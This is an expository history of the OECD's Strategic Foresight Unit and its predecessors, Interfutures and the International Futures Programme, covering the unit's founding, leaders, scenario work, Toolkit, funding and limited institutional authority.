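# The OECD Strategic Foresight Unit: history and institutional place

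## What strategic foresight is, and how the OECD practised it before the unit

The Strategic Foresight Unit is a small team at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based organisation of mostly high-income democracies. It explores several ways the world might develop and helps governments and OECD staff prepare for them. Rafał Kierzenkowski, who heads the unit, writes in *Strategic Foresight in Geopolitics* (2026) that it is part of the Office of the Secretary-General. The OECD did this kind of work for decades before the unit existed.

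### The parts of the OECD

The Council governs the OECD, and each member country has an ambassador on it. Once a year, ministers meet in place of the ambassadors, and this Ministerial Council Meeting sets the organisation's direction. Below the Council, committees of delegates from the member countries each oversee one field of policy, such as trade, education or the environment. The permanent staff form the Secretariat, under the Secretary-General. Most of them work in directorates organised by subject, while the Office of the Secretary-General supports the Secretary-General directly.

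Ministers instruct both the OECD's committees and its staff. In May 1990, for instance, they invited the Secretary-General and the relevant committees to deepen the OECD's monitoring of structural reform, and asked the Secretary-General to report back a year later on international climate work. The OECD's *Communique* (1990) is largely a list of such requests. But much of the OECD's work also starts below ministerial level. *The Role of the OECD in International Foresight*, a 2015 article by Angela Wilkinson from her time at the OECD, describes an organisation with no executive board in charge of strategic planning. Priorities emerge from exchanges among ministers, ambassadors, the Secretary-General's office and thousands of national experts in the committees, and must fit a rigid budget cycle.

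A team that looks decades ahead does not fit easily into such a structure. In a directorate, it has a committee to serve but covers only one subject, while a team placed alongside the Secretary-General can work across subjects but has to find its own audience. The OECD has used both arrangements for its futures work.

### Foresight and forecasting

The OECD (2021) defines strategic foresight as "the structured exploration of possible futures and their implications for decisions made today". Forecasters estimate what will happen, or how probable it is, usually from data and a model. People doing foresight instead assume that several futures are plausible and ask what each would mean for a choice they have to make now.

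This work often uses horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change, and scenarios, each of which describes one plausible future. Planners use several scenarios together to test their assumptions. Cass-Beggs, Markle and colleagues, who wrote as members of the unit, describe scanning and scenarios as leading to the design of strategies that should work in a wide range of circumstances.

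Two pieces of OECD work show the difference. In July 2014 the Economics Department published *Shifting Gear*, a projection of the world economy over the next 50 years, to about 2060. Wilkinson calls it a "conditional projection", meaning that the figures follow if the assumptions behind them hold. Economists working this way use a model to extend measured trends along a single baseline path, and can then calculate how much a reform would raise or lower it.

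Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe three possible futures for 2035, with no baseline. In *Multitrack World*, states have drifted into clusters with separate digital systems and little trust between them. In *Virtual Worlds*, most human interaction takes place on a shared virtual platform, and governments bargain with the companies that supply the equipment. In *Vulnerable World*, humanity faces threats to its existence that only near-perfect global cooperation could contain. The team assigns no probabilities and warns that the three scenarios are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The scenarios are useful because they raise questions that a fifty-year growth projection cannot. For example, the OECD compares countries' policies and spreads the practices that work best, which presupposes some agreement on what "best" means. In *Multitrack World* that agreement is gone, so the reader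 has to ask what an OECD would then be for.

The projection reaches much further ahead than the scenarios, so the two methods are not distinguished by how far ahead they look. "Any forecast, in effect, assumes a scenario," Wilkinson writes, and in her view scenario work can both complement an economic model and challenge it. She also concedes that policy communities used to statistical evidence find scenarios easy to dismiss. They have a point, because a scenario can't be checked against the outcome as a forecast can. A scenario that never comes about has not failed, since its worth depends on whether it improved somebody's decision, which is much harder to establish.

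### Interfutures

The OECD's interest in the future dates from the 1960s, and its first large project in the field was partly a challenge to the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists and planners with roots in the OECD's own work. According to the historian Jenny Andersson's *The future of the Western world* (2019), the OECD's Science Policy Committee published a survey of technological forecasting by the consultant Erich Jantsch in 1967. A year later, Jantsch and Alexander King, a leading figure in the OECD's science work, held a seminar at Bellagio in Italy that led to the creation of the Club. In 1972 the Club published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model of the world to argue that population and industrial growth had to be reined in. The OECD's economics department disagreed and began re-examining the forecasts.

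In May 1975 ministers agreed, at the request of the Japanese government, to set up a research project, later known as Interfutures, on the long-term future of the industrial countries and their relations with developing countries. Houée (1980), in *Face aux futurs*, a French summary of the final report, also writes that the Council commissioned the project in 1975. The Dutch government's scientific advisory council, WRR (1980), dates the launch to early 1976. Both dates can be right if work began some months after the decision.

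According to Andersson, Japan had its own reasons for supporting the project, because its officials had seen people in the West turn against some of the results of rapid growth and feared the same would happen in Japan, where growth had been even faster. The Toyota Foundation, which was particularly interested in changing values, helped pay for the project, as did the Ford Foundation and the German Marshall Fund. Jacques Lesourne, a French engineer and economist who had founded a systems analysis consultancy, directed the work. According to the WRR, the project had more than twenty staff under him, a steering committee of the contributing countries and an advisory panel of ten eminent people. Andersson describes a team of forty consultants.

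Lesourne's team was asked to assess for governments "alternative patterns of longer-term world economic development" and what these meant for policy. It spent the first years examining the world models then in circulation, rejected them, and from about 1977 wrote scenarios instead. According to the WRR, the team built these by combining assumptions about three matters.

| Matter | Alternative assumptions |
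|---|---|
| Relations among the industrial countries | Openness and stability; or trade conflicts between the United States, Japan and the European Community; or growing tension inside the Community |
| Relations with the Third World | Closer ties through negotiation and trade; or looser ties as many countries choose self-reliance; or regional groups around powers such as Brazil; or blocs that join rich and poor countries |
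| Society within the industrial countries | Post-war values and steady growth in productivity; or the same values with social conflict and modest growth; or fast-changing values and low growth; or high growth that slowly changes values and so sustains itself |

This produced six scenarios. The high-growth scenario takes the first assumption in every row. In the North-South alienation scenario, the industrial countries stay open to one another, but poorer countries turn to self-reliance, and social conflict in the rich countries holds growth down. Two moderate-growth scenarios differ in whether productivity in the industrial countries converges or diverges. In the "new growth" scenario, Western societies adapt their values quickly and move to new patterns of output and consumption. The last scenario describes a retreat into protectionism.

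The OECD published the final report, *Facing the Future*, in 1979. Its first guideline for member countries was to restore economic growth and treat continued growth as a legitimate aim of government. Lesourne's team expected growth to meet no long-term physical limits. It saw the real obstacles as political and social: rigid institutions, disputes over the distribution of income, and a public that had begun to question profit and the market. To overcome them, the team recommended close cooperation among the industrial countries, open trade and an open attitude towards the Third World. But it doubted that all the major governments would adopt the necessary policies at the same time, and admitted that moderate growth had "some plausibility".

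It is doubtful that Interfutures kept several futures open, as the definition of foresight requires. The team wrote that the order of the scenarios implied no judgement of their value or likelihood, but the WRR did not believe this. It read the high-growth scenario as the standard and most of the others as departures that the team called "disquieting" or "far from satisfactory". In the WRR's view, only the new-growth scenario had some logic of its own, and the team had not developed it enough to make it an equal alternative. The WRR had a motive to find a dominant vision, because it wanted one that Dutch readers could argue with. Still, it supported the charge with many passages from the report, and the recommendations do point one way, with the alternatives serving more as warnings than as futures to plan for.

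Andersson goes further and argues that the whole Interfutures project had a political purpose, which was to answer two radical pictures of the future, *The Limits to Growth* and the New International Economic Order. The second was a programme that developing countries had carried through the United Nations General Assembly in 1974, asserting their right to development and to control of their own natural resources. On her account, Lesourne's team countered both with the image of an expanding world market under Western leadership, an outlook she calls "proto-neoliberal", and used scenarios to persuade as well as to analyse. The scenarios were meant to give Western voters a hopeful reason to accept economic adjustment, and to draw the faster-industrialising countries away from a united Third World front.

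Andersson's best evidence comes from the OECD's archives. One internal draft rejected the idea of shared world problems with the words "Their problems are not ours", and the group dismissed the UN's use of global models as biased against Western interests. Such papers are good evidence of what the project's staff thought, but weaker evidence of why ministers created it. Andersson's claim that ministers wanted a reply to the Club of Rome relies heavily on the fact that the same 1975 meeting reaffirmed the case for growth, and Japan's worry about social values was a somewhat different concern. Member countries also disagreed with each other. Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands had supported the developing countries' declaration, and the final report gave it less space than the drafts had. Other sources do support Andersson's account of the work's general direction. In 1980 the WRR found the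 published report's conclusions so close to the OECD's founding aims that it treated them as having the organisation's backing. Wilkinson, writing from inside the OECD, says that the project refuted some of the Club of Rome's arguments.

### The International Futures Programme

Interfutures ended with its report, but the International Futures Programme, which took up the work about a decade later, was a standing activity. A one-page notice (OECD, 1993) described its three parts: a computerised "information base" of long-term studies that officials could search; a worldwide network of people in government and business interested in long-term questions; and the OECD Forum for the Future, which held conferences and workshops.

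The OECD's *Long-Term Prospects for the World Economy* (1992), a paper from one of those conferences, began by projecting growth to 2000 of about 3 per cent a year for world output, between 3 and 4 per cent for Japan and well over 5.5 per cent for the Asia-Pacific region. It then discussed what could upset this "basically optimistic outlook", including the future of the trading system, a possible shortage of world saving and the confusion in the former Soviet Union. It did not develop these uncertainties into full scenarios, but later projects went further in that direction. Wilkinson credits the programme with scenario analysis of the bioeconomy, the space economy, critical infrastructure and the future of families, and with a form of horizon scanning in which staff collected trends from the media and other organisations' publications. Other studies dealt with air transport, risk management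 and the economic uses of the oceans.

Sources disagree about when the International Futures Programme began. *International Futures Programme (IFP) publications and studies*, the OECD's archive page for the programme, gives 1990, as do Cass-Beggs and colleagues. Wilkinson says it started "at the end of the 1990s", but the 1993 notice describes it as already running. She also counts a 1994 report among the work of the "late 1990s". In a confidential paper on relations with the fast-growing Asian economies, the OECD (1990) proposed an informal meeting under the auspices of the Forum for the Future. Participants would compare national projections, look for inconsistencies between them and perhaps prepare several scenarios for the world economy in 2000. A page of the paper's annex carries a fax date of 10 September 1990. The paper names only the Forum, not the wider programme, but it is consistent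 with a 1990 start.

It is less clear who decided to create the programme. Ministers had ordered Interfutures, but their communiqué of May 1990 does not mention a futures programme. The initiative may therefore have come from the Secretariat, although an omission from one document is weak evidence.

The programme's place in the early 1990s is better documented. The 1993 notice directed all enquiries to the Advisory Unit to the Secretary-General, so the programme then sat close to the head of the organisation, much as the Strategic Foresight Unit does now. The Advisory Unit was still producing futures work three years later, when Michalski, Miller and Stevens (1996) gave it as their address in their conference overview in *China in the 21st Century*. Wolfgang Michalski had been a consultant to Interfutures, so the two efforts had at least one person in common.

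The OECD now lists the programme's studies on the website of its science and technology directorate, a specialised part of the Secretariat. They appear under innovation policy for space and oceans, two of the fields that the programme had helped to open up. The page does not give the year the programme ended, and the studies' location does not show when any staff were transferred.

Wilkinson writes that by the end of 2010 foresight had become part of the work of the whole OECD, with directorates using a variety of tools and techniques. The difficulty now was coordinating this scattered work and making sense of the results.

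## How the unit was founded, and who has led and staffed it

The OECD formed its Strategic Foresight Unit between mid-2013 and mid-2015, when Angel Gurría was Secretary-General. During that time it decided to strengthen its foresight, assigned a counsellor to do so, and began to refer to a unit, though only the decision can be dated with confidence.

### The decision, the counsellor and the unit

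In 2012 the OECD launched New Approaches to Economic Challenges (NAEC), a review of what the financial crisis had revealed about its own analysis. In this context, Gurría used his Strategic Orientations for 2013, the document in which the Secretary-General proposes priorities to ministers, to discuss the long term. He wrote that new economic realities and "upcoming megatrends" would require the OECD to look further ahead. He also mentioned scanning the horizon for future challenges, but not strategic foresight. The *Secretary-General's Report to Ministers 2013* (2013) includes this document and a two-page account of the Office of the Secretary-General. The account covers the office's work on skills, innovation, green growth and gender. It mentions no foresight team, but it is so short that it could have left out a small one.

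Ministers did not ask for foresight that year either. In the OECD's *Ministerial Council Statement* (2013), adopted on 30 May, they welcomed Gurría's role in proposing new initiatives, including in his Strategic Orientations. They also welcomed a "forward looking agenda", by which they meant the OECD's work on rebuilding trust in governments, markets and institutions.

The decision came in 2014. In that year's Strategic Orientations, which Wilkinson quotes, Gurría proposed reinforcing the OECD's "forecasting and strategic foresight capacity" and developing a "horizon scanning network" that would alert countries to threats and opportunities. At their May meeting, ministers encouraged the OECD to keep its forecasting under review and "to strengthen its strategic foresight capabilities". Wilkinson also attributes the ministers' words to Gurría's document, but they are from the ministers' own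 statement, which the OECD reprinted in its *Secretary-General's Report to Ministers 2015* (2015).

The ministers only "encourage" the OECD to strengthen foresight, whereas in the same part of the statement they "call on" it to bring the results of NAEC into its regular activities. They did not ask for a unit or a new post. They were backing work that the Secretariat had already started, since the OECD had held an exhibition of foresight methods for its staff in January 2014, before the ministers met.

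Wilkinson's article in the March/April 2015 issue of *Japan SPOTLIGHT*, a magazine on Japan and the world economy, gives her title as counsellor for strategic foresight. The World Energy Council, an international energy body she later joined, writes that she "led the upgrade" of the OECD's foresight. She was therefore probably at the OECD by 2014, but neither source gives a starting date.

The unit appears in the OECD's 2015 report, which contains an organisation chart dated June of that year. According to the report, the Office of the Secretary-General "houses the Strategic Foresight unit" along with two other small bodies, the Knowledge Sharing Alliance and the Roundtable on Sustainable Development. The report does not give the unit's date of creation or describe its tasks, but it shows that the name was in use by mid-2015. The team could have existed for a year or more by then, perhaps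 without a formal name.

### The foresight upgrade

Wilkinson lists more than ten regular outlooks and trend reports that the OECD was already producing, on subjects from agriculture to migration. Most of them extended measurable trends, and different directorates produced them separately. She describes the upgrade as a response to both problems and says its action plan followed long consultation with directorate staff.

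The plan's two principles were that foresight had to be part of policy design and advice from the start ("built-in, not bolted on") and that it had to offer insights that better forecasting alone could not provide. Wilkinson uses "present futures" for the forecaster's view that the future flows out of the present, and "futures present" for the approach of bringing several futures into today's discussion, though she swaps the labels in one passage.

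The two principles are in tension, because a foresight team that keeps surprising a directorate's economists may never become part of their routine, but foresight that fits easily into that routine may only confirm what they already think. Wilkinson responded by working on four sets of capabilities at once: tools and methods, ways of working, partnerships, and strategic planning.

Under tools and methods, she wanted to use scenarios alongside economic models. A model can identify the best choice if its assumptions hold, and scenarios help policymakers find a choice that would still be acceptable if the assumptions fail. More than 100 OECD staff attended the January 2014 exhibition, which showed how newer, more collaborative methods differed from model-based projections and could complement them. The exhibition also helped the OECD decide to invest in coordinated horizon scanning, wider use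 of exploratory scenarios, and structured conversations about policy based on those scenarios.

The main change to ways of working was coordinated scanning, in which directorates would pool the early signs of change they noticed. This was partly to catch what Wilkinson calls "orphaned issues", which nobody takes up because they belong to no single policy field. Staff would also look beyond the two to five years covered by the OECD's budgets and national elections. She did not expect such a system to reveal the future. Its value would depend on whether people used its findings when designing and reviewing policies.

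The partnerships were with governments. In September 2014 the OECD tried out a foresight workshop in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, as part of a new kind of country review for developing economies. Thirty senior policymakers and several representatives of civil society described the future they wanted for the country and looked for changes that might affect it. In November more than 40 government foresight experts met under OECD auspices, and the group became the Government Foresight Community.

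In strategic planning, Wilkinson wanted to use foresight to question beliefs that the OECD took for granted, such as the idea that the benefits of growth trickle down to everyone. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because she also writes that foresight should "help accelerate and embed the new economic narrative on wellbeing", a view of progress that the OECD was already promoting. Critics of Interfutures had objected that its team used scenarios to defend economic growth. Using them to promote well-being invites the same objection, because in both cases the organisation has chosen its preferred future before the exercise begins. Wilkinson adds that foresight should keep looking for what might come after that narrative, which leaves some room for other views of progress.

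Her article mostly sets out a plan that she was in charge of carrying out. Gurría's Strategic Orientations for 2015 offer some confirmation that the work had begun. He wrote that over the previous year the directorates and the Global Strategy Group, a forum of senior national officials, had "begun to use strategic foresight", and that the OECD was setting up a coordinated scanning system. It was also starting to use exploratory scenarios alongside its long-term projections. However, foresight is not among the six top objectives he set for 2015-16.

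The word "foresight" may also have spread faster than the method. According to the OECD's 2015 report, a large project on ageing was to produce a "policy foresight model" from household data. Policymakers would use it to judge whether higher pensions, better skills for older workers or healthier lifestyles would do most to reduce pensioner poverty. The model could be very useful, but comparing the effects of policies is closer to forecasting than to foresight as the OECD now defines it.

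### Whether the unit continues the International Futures Programme

The unit can reasonably be seen as the successor to the International Futures Programme. Both took a long-term view across subjects and, at least in the programme's early years, both worked close to the Secretary-General. The web portal, community of government practitioners and annual foresight forum that Wilkinson proposed for the unit resemble the programme's database, network and forum. She also treats the history as continuous, calling the upgrade a "third era" of foresight at the OECD.

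Their main tasks differed, however. The programme carried out studies of particular subjects, while the upgrade was an attempt to change how other people worked in the directorates and in national governments. The programme's network also included people from business, whereas the new community was for governments.

No known document records a transfer of staff, money or mandate from the programme to the unit. In Wilkinson's account, foresight spread through the directorates between the programme and the upgrade. The science and technology directorate, not the unit, now lists the programme's studies. The unit's first two heads came from outside the OECD, so they did not provide a link either. The unit took up the programme's purpose and some of its methods, but it was probably a new team, not the old one renamed. Personnel records or internal budgets could still show otherwise.

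### The heads of the unit

Three people are known to have led the OECD's foresight work since the upgrade began.

Angela Wilkinson came from corporate and academic scenario planning. She had spent nearly a decade as a senior member of the global scenario team at Shell, the oil company that did much to make scenarios a business planning tool. According to the World Energy Council, she was also director of scenario planning and futures research at the University of Oxford and had contributed to more than 100 futures studies. She describes public policy as "a framing contest", in which people with different values struggle over how to define a problem, and she saw scenarios as a safe way for them to argue about it.

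Her departure date is uncertain. The World Energy Council's undated announcement calls her the OECD's "former Head of Strategic Foresight" and refers to the World Energy Congress of October 2016 as past. She could have left the OECD well before the announcement, so it does not show whether the post was empty before her successor arrived.

Duncan Cass-Beggs joined in December 2016 as Counsellor for Strategic Foresight. He came from the Canadian government, where he had most recently been Director of Strategic Foresight at Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight organisation. Unlike Wilkinson, he had done foresight work inside a government, for officials much like those the unit advises. He had studied economics and political science at McGill University and political science at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London.

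The OECD staff profile *Duncan Cass-Beggs* describes his mandate to strengthen foresight across the organisation and bring "a stronger future focus to global dialogue on key ...". He explored disruptive changes that could occur and asked which policies would adapt best to them, as in the three global scenarios for 2035 that he wrote with colleagues. He left in 2022 and later joined the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

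Rafał Kierzenkowski took over in mid-January 2023, at least a couple of weeks and possibly several months after his predecessor left. It is not clear who ran the unit in the meantime. He is the first of the three to come from within the OECD. He is an economist who worked at the Banque de France, the French central bank, before joining the OECD in 2007. His OECD events profile, *Rafał Kierzenkowski*, lists seven countries whose economies he helped to monitor and analyse, including France, Poland, Tunisia and the United Kingdom. In March 2018 he became Deputy Chief of Staff and Senior Advisor in the Office of the Secretary-General, where he advised the OECD's leadership on economic policy.

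This background gives him an advantage that neither predecessor had. Wilkinson had warned that policy communities attached to statistical evidence easily reject scenarios, and Kierzenkowski had spent years in such a community. He also already knew the office in which the unit sits. But an insider may find it harder to challenge assumptions he has worked with for fifteen years. The unit can get outside advice on methods from a group described in the OECD's *Expert Group on Strategic Foresight*. Kierzenkowski chairs the group jointly with Aaron Maniam of the University of Oxford, and it has ten other members.

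Kierzenkowski's title is Senior Counsellor, whereas Cass-Beggs was Counsellor, but the published profiles do not explain whether the change reflects a higher rank for the unit or his own seniority. In January 2026 he spoke for the unit at a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. The OECD's profile *Rafał Kierzenkowski* still listed him as the unit's head in July 2026.

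### The staff

Much less is known about the people who have worked under these three. Their names appear mainly on publications. Alanna Markle, then a member of the unit, wrote the 2035 scenarios with Cass-Beggs and others, and Hamish Hobbs has written on AI. In her 2015 article, Wilkinson thanks two OECD colleagues, Juan Yermo and Deirdre Culley, for contributing to earlier drafts, but does not say that either belonged to the unit.

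Counting the names on publications does not give the size of the team. People who wrote papers in different years may never have worked there at the same time, and a joint paper can include people from other directorates. Someone who spends the year running workshops for governments may not be named on any publication. Members of the expert group do not count towards the total either. Stuart Candy, for example, works at the Tecnológico de Monterrey, a Mexican university. Publications can confirm that someone did a particular piece of work, but only a dated staff list or budget would show how many people the unit employs.

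## What the unit is mandated to do, and what authority it has

The unit takes its mandate from the Programme of Work and Budget, the plan in which member countries agree what the OECD will do and pay for. In January 2026 Kierzenkowski listed the unit's three priorities under this plan: strengthen foresight within the OECD to improve its analysis and advice, support governments' own foresight capacity, and apply foresight to OECD priorities and global policy debates.

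Inside the OECD, for example, the unit studied what could disrupt plans to reach net-zero emissions, as part of a cross-directorate project on climate and economic resilience. For governments, it runs a network of practitioners and a training programme. Its contributions to wider debates include scenarios for senior national officials and a study of the future of gold. The unit advises, teaches and brings people together, but it cannot require a directorate or a government to act on its findings.

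### The Government Foresight Community

The network is the unit's oldest activity. It grew out of a meeting of about 40 experts in November 2014. The OECD (2020) counted 259 participants at the seventh annual meeting in October 2020, with an average of 150 taking part each day. Attendance had grown partly because the pandemic moved the meeting online, which let people join for a single session. The OECD now puts the whole network at more than 1,100 professionals from over 50 countries.

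At the 2020 meeting, forty contributors presented recent projects or asked colleagues for advice on their plans. In another session, participants worked with "wild cards", unlikely events that would have large effects, such as the collapse of critical information infrastructure or a worldwide turn to vegetarianism. They traced what each would mean for their own field. One participant wrote afterwards that their government would use the cards to challenge colleagues' scenarios. Comments like this show that officials found the meeting useful, but not that it changed any policy.

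The community now meets in Paris every October, by invitation, for one day on methods and institutions and another on a policy theme. There is also an open online meeting in April and a series of online masterclasses. Members also help with the OECD's own foresight projects. In 2020, they tested three of the unit's draft scenarios about the future of the OECD.

### Global Scenarios 2035

Those drafts led to *Global Scenarios 2035* (Cass-Beggs et al.), which the unit prepared for the OECD's 60th anniversary in 2021. Gurría explained in the foreword that the report was meant to inform thinking about the OECD's own future, rather than any one policy issue, as a new Secretary-General prepared to take over.

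Markle and Docherty, two of the unit's analysts, write that the OECD's leadership commissioned the scenarios. The team scanned for forces that could disrupt global cooperation over the next fifteen years and revised its list with specialists from several directorates. It then wrote one-paragraph prototype scenarios, each designed to challenge an assumption that mattered to the OECD.

| Scenario | Assumption it challenges | Question it raises for the OECD |
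|---|---|---|
| Multitrack World | OECD members will remain united | How could the OECD be a bridge between competing clusters of countries with different values? |
| Virtual Worlds | Policy issues in virtual life will grow only modestly | What relationships would it need with companies and other non-state bodies? |
| Vulnerable World | Future global challenges will be about as surmountable as past ones | What could it contribute to governing the resources and risks that all countries share? |

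The third scenario was "Out of this World" at the October 2020 meeting, but "Vulnerable World" had replaced it by publication. According to Cass-Beggs and colleagues, the team discussed longer versions with partners that included Policy Horizons Canada, where Cass-Beggs had worked before, and the Strategic Futures Group at the US National Intelligence Council. Students from three universities also contributed, and came up with some of the titles. Finally, ambassadors, senior managers and staff considered in workshops what the scenarios implied for the OECD's purpose, values, relationships and operations. The organisers also asked each participant for one new step that the OECD could take immediately.

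Markle and Docherty argue that a scenario process is complete only when people have used the scenarios for their intended purpose. It is hard to tell whether that happened here. The workshops brought the scenarios to the people who run the OECD, and the team turned their answers into the suggestions at the end of the report. But there is no known evidence that Mathias Cormann, who succeeded Gurría in mid-2021, used the scenarios to choose his priorities. He does not mention them in the OECD's *The Secretary-General's Strategic Orientations for the 2023-24 Biennium* (2022).

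### The Toolkit

Under Cormann the unit has made more of its work usable without its help. The main example is the OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* (2025), a manual for testing policies against futures that the policies' designers did not expect. According to Kierzenkowski, the Toolkit contains 25 possible disruptions between 2030 and 2050, a five-step process, guides for running workshops, and case studies. Users challenge the assumptions behind a policy, create scenarios, stress-test their strategy against them, and draw up an action plan.

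The Toolkit seems to have grown out of the unit's climate work under Cass-Beggs. The OECD wrote in its report on the community's 2021 meeting that the team was developing a "foresight toolkit" for net-zero strategies, covering the same two decades. Participants discussed disruptions including "Authoritarianism Rising", and the 2025 Toolkit has one called "Rising Authoritarianism".

The 2021 version shows how the team built a disruption. The team started with uncertainty about whether governments around the world would become more or less democratic. It then wrote down most planners' assumption that majorities will go on preferring democracy, and described a future in which that assumption fails. In this future, support for populist authoritarian governments spreads, including in well-established Western democracies. Once in power, the new leaders take control of the media, courts, elections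 and security forces, and they help aspiring autocrats elsewhere. The team concluded that, for climate policy, this might mean giving authoritarian governments a much larger part in setting global standards, and that negotiators would struggle to reach agreements if they no longer accepted the same facts.

Suppose a ministry plans to tax imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. The plan depends on honest emissions data from its trading partners. If some of those partners brought their statistics offices under political control, the ministry would need another way to check the figures, and it could start developing one now. Stress-testing the plan in this way helps the ministry find out how badly the plan would fare if authoritarianism spread, even if the ministry doesn't believe that it will.

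By 2026 the disruption was no longer specific to climate policy. Kierzenkowski summarises it as anti-democratic leaders undermining global cooperation, tightening repression at home and trying to destabilise individual democracies, a scenario that a trade or defence ministry could use just as well. The Toolkit gives two sets of policy options for each disruption. The first is for a future in which the disruption has already happened, and is speculative. The second is for preparing today and rests on OECD research, so a cautious government can use it without relying on the unit's guesses about the 2040s.

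The unit also uses indicators of long-term trends and possible disruptions to give its scenarios some quantitative support. This partly answers the old complaint that scenarios lack evidence. Data can show that a trend is under way, but not that it will lead to the future a scenario describes.

### Advisers, trainees and outside backers

Cormann announced the Expert Group on Strategic Foresight on 6 February 2025 at a conference on safe and ethical AI, according to the McGuinness Institute, a New Zealand think tank whose founder is a member of the group. The group is separate from the Expert Group on AI Futures. Its members support the unit informally by advising on emerging topics and methods, and come from institutions including the United Nations Development Programme and Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund. The OECD's description of the group does not give it power to approve or block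 the unit's work.

The unit's support for governments has included research and training. *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2022), part of a joint research project with Slovakia's environment ministry, presents lessons about making foresight a lasting part of government. The newer Policy Foresight Training Programme is a year-long, three-phase course for groups of mid-level and senior officials from member countries. Each participant has to bring a problem that their organisation is dealing with, which should make the training more useful than a course built on invented cases.

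The OECD describes the programme as demand-driven and fully cost-recovered. The unit can therefore offer it without drawing on the OECD's core budget, but only to those who can pay. Governments that already value foresight are the most likely to do so, and they may not be the ones that most need the training.

Outside backers also support two of the unit's research projects. Switzerland and the United Kingdom, both important centres of the gold trade, support its work on the future of gold. Kierzenkowski's outline covers gold as a critical mineral, a hedge against uncertainty and a means of evading sanctions. It also covers gold's possible role in new digital currencies, such as the "Unit", a prototype linked to the BRICS group of emerging economies and backed 40 per cent by gold.

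The other project concerns the governance of climate cooling, or deliberate attempts to cool the Earth, for example by reflecting more sunlight into space. It belongs to a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. The OECD is to review the scientific literature and the existing rules. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is to write scenarios, and the University of Leeds is to run crisis simulations. Kierzenkowski expected all four pieces of work in 2026.

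Tight budgets help to explain why a small unit would look for such support. Gurría complained in the OECD's *2020 Strategic Orientations of the Secretary-General* (2020) that members had constrained the Secretariat by freezing the budget for 2019-20 in cash terms. But outside backers influence which futures the unit studies. An agency that funds research on cooling the planet also has an interest in how governments regulate it. This does not show that the findings will be slanted. Kierzenkowski did not give the amount or form of the support.

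Since 2022 the OECD has tightened its rules on accepting voluntary contributions and given members more information about them. According to its *Corporate Reform and Management Excellence Agenda* (2026), the OECD expanded its vetting of grants from non-member economies and private donors. The known backers of the gold and climate projects are two member governments and a public agency of one of them, so the general rules matter more for these projects than the expanded vetting.

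### What the Secretary-General's office gives the unit

The unit's place in the Office of the Secretary-General gives it access to the people who set the OECD's direction. Gurría and Cormann both addressed the annual meetings of its network, and ambassadors took part in its workshops on the OECD's future. In 2023 the unit prepared scenarios for a meeting of the Global Strategy Group, the forum of senior national officials. The meeting was about redesigning public policies for new geopolitical conditions, particularly public finances and the OECD's own role. The scenarios dealt with how to make trade and supply chains more resilient while paying for the green transition, and with how to respond to demographic change and strengthen relations with developing and emerging economies.

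That meeting may have carried the unit's ideas further. In the OECD's *The Secretary-General's Strategic Orientations for the 2025-26 Biennium and Beyond* (2024), Cormann listed the meeting among the influences on his views, but he also listed ministerial meetings and his talks with leaders and ambassadors. He would probably have written about supply chains and ageing populations anyway. The unit had a way to influence the Secretary-General's priorities, but it is not clear how much it changed them.

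The unit can also work across subjects. In 2021 the OECD described its task as leading the adoption of futures thinking throughout the organisation and helping directorates and committees to give members "future-ready policy advice". But the unit has to lead by persuasion. The *Independent External Evaluation of the OECD* (2023), by the British consultancy IOD PARC, describes a decentralised organisation in which directorates manage themselves. Some of them do foresight without the unit. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, for example, has worked on foresight in the governments of Finland and Ireland.

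The unit has no committee of its own, so it has to find an audience for each project. It also cannot set standards, because the OECD develops its policy guidelines and legal instruments through the committees and their working parties. If the unit thought governments needed common rules on climate cooling, it would have to persuade a committee or the Council to write them.

### Whether a report by the unit states OECD policy

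The policy options in the Toolkit are not official OECD recommendations, although they come from an OECD office and appear in an OECD publication. The OECD published the Toolkit under the responsibility of the Secretary-General, with a notice that its opinions and arguments "do not necessarily reflect the official views" of member countries. The same notice appears in the World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025).

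Gurría's and Cormann's Strategic Orientations carry a similar notice, although they are the Secretary-General's own proposals to ministers, so the notice is not a sign that the OECD trusts foresight less than its other work. In the reports on the Government Foresight Community's meetings, the OECD goes further and warns readers not to treat the ideas as the position of any organisation, including the OECD.

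An OECD text carries more weight when the members have agreed on it. OECD standards are based on consensus, though most are not legally binding on governments. Ministers made this distinction at their June 2026 meeting, when they "welcomed" a new Recommendation of the Council on quantum technologies but only "noted" Cormann's Strategic Orientations (OECD, 2026). A report by the unit is therefore an official publication for which the Secretary-General is responsible, but it does not commit the members to anything. Its proposals could become OECD policy only if the members agreed on them.

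This weakness has an advantage, because the unit can describe futures that no member has to endorse, such as ones in which established Western democracies fall to authoritarian leaders or the OECD's own members drift apart. Delegates might well object to such futures if they had to approve every line by consensus.

### Gurría, Cormann and the word "foresight"

In the OECD's *Strategic Orientations of the Secretary-General* (2017), Gurría called stronger foresight capacity "fundamental to stay ahead of the curve" and promised to bring foresight into all areas of work. He also listed "Anticipation & Foresight" among five elements of the OECD's "DNA". In 2020 he wrote that it remained critical to strengthen this capacity and use it in every key policy area that faced rapid change, particularly after COVID-19.

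The word does not appear in Cormann's Strategic Orientations of 2022 or 2024, or in the OECD's *The Secretary-General's Strategic Orientations for 2027–30* (2026), which he issued that May. His closest references are to anticipation. In 2024 he wrote that the OECD must "anticipate" new technologies and referred to its framework for their "anticipatory governance". The 2026 text mentions a task force on anticipating migration.

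Cormann's omission of the word "foresight" does not show that he has demoted the unit. He had already left the word out in June 2022, before the 2023 scenarios, the Toolkit and the Expert Group, which he announced himself. The budget is better evidence. His Orientations for 2025-26 do not mention foresight, but the Programme of Work and Budget for the same two years included support for governments' foresight capacity as a priority.

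Gurría's documents were yearly and discussed at length how the OECD should think and work, which gave him an obvious place to mention foresight. Cormann's are shorter, cover two or more years and deal mostly with policy subjects. Length cannot fully explain the difference in how the two men treat foresight, however, because Cormann names dozens of databases, forums and programmes. He apparently did not consider foresight one of the achievements or plans that ministers most needed to hear about. This difference in emphasis may matter when members decide what to pay for.

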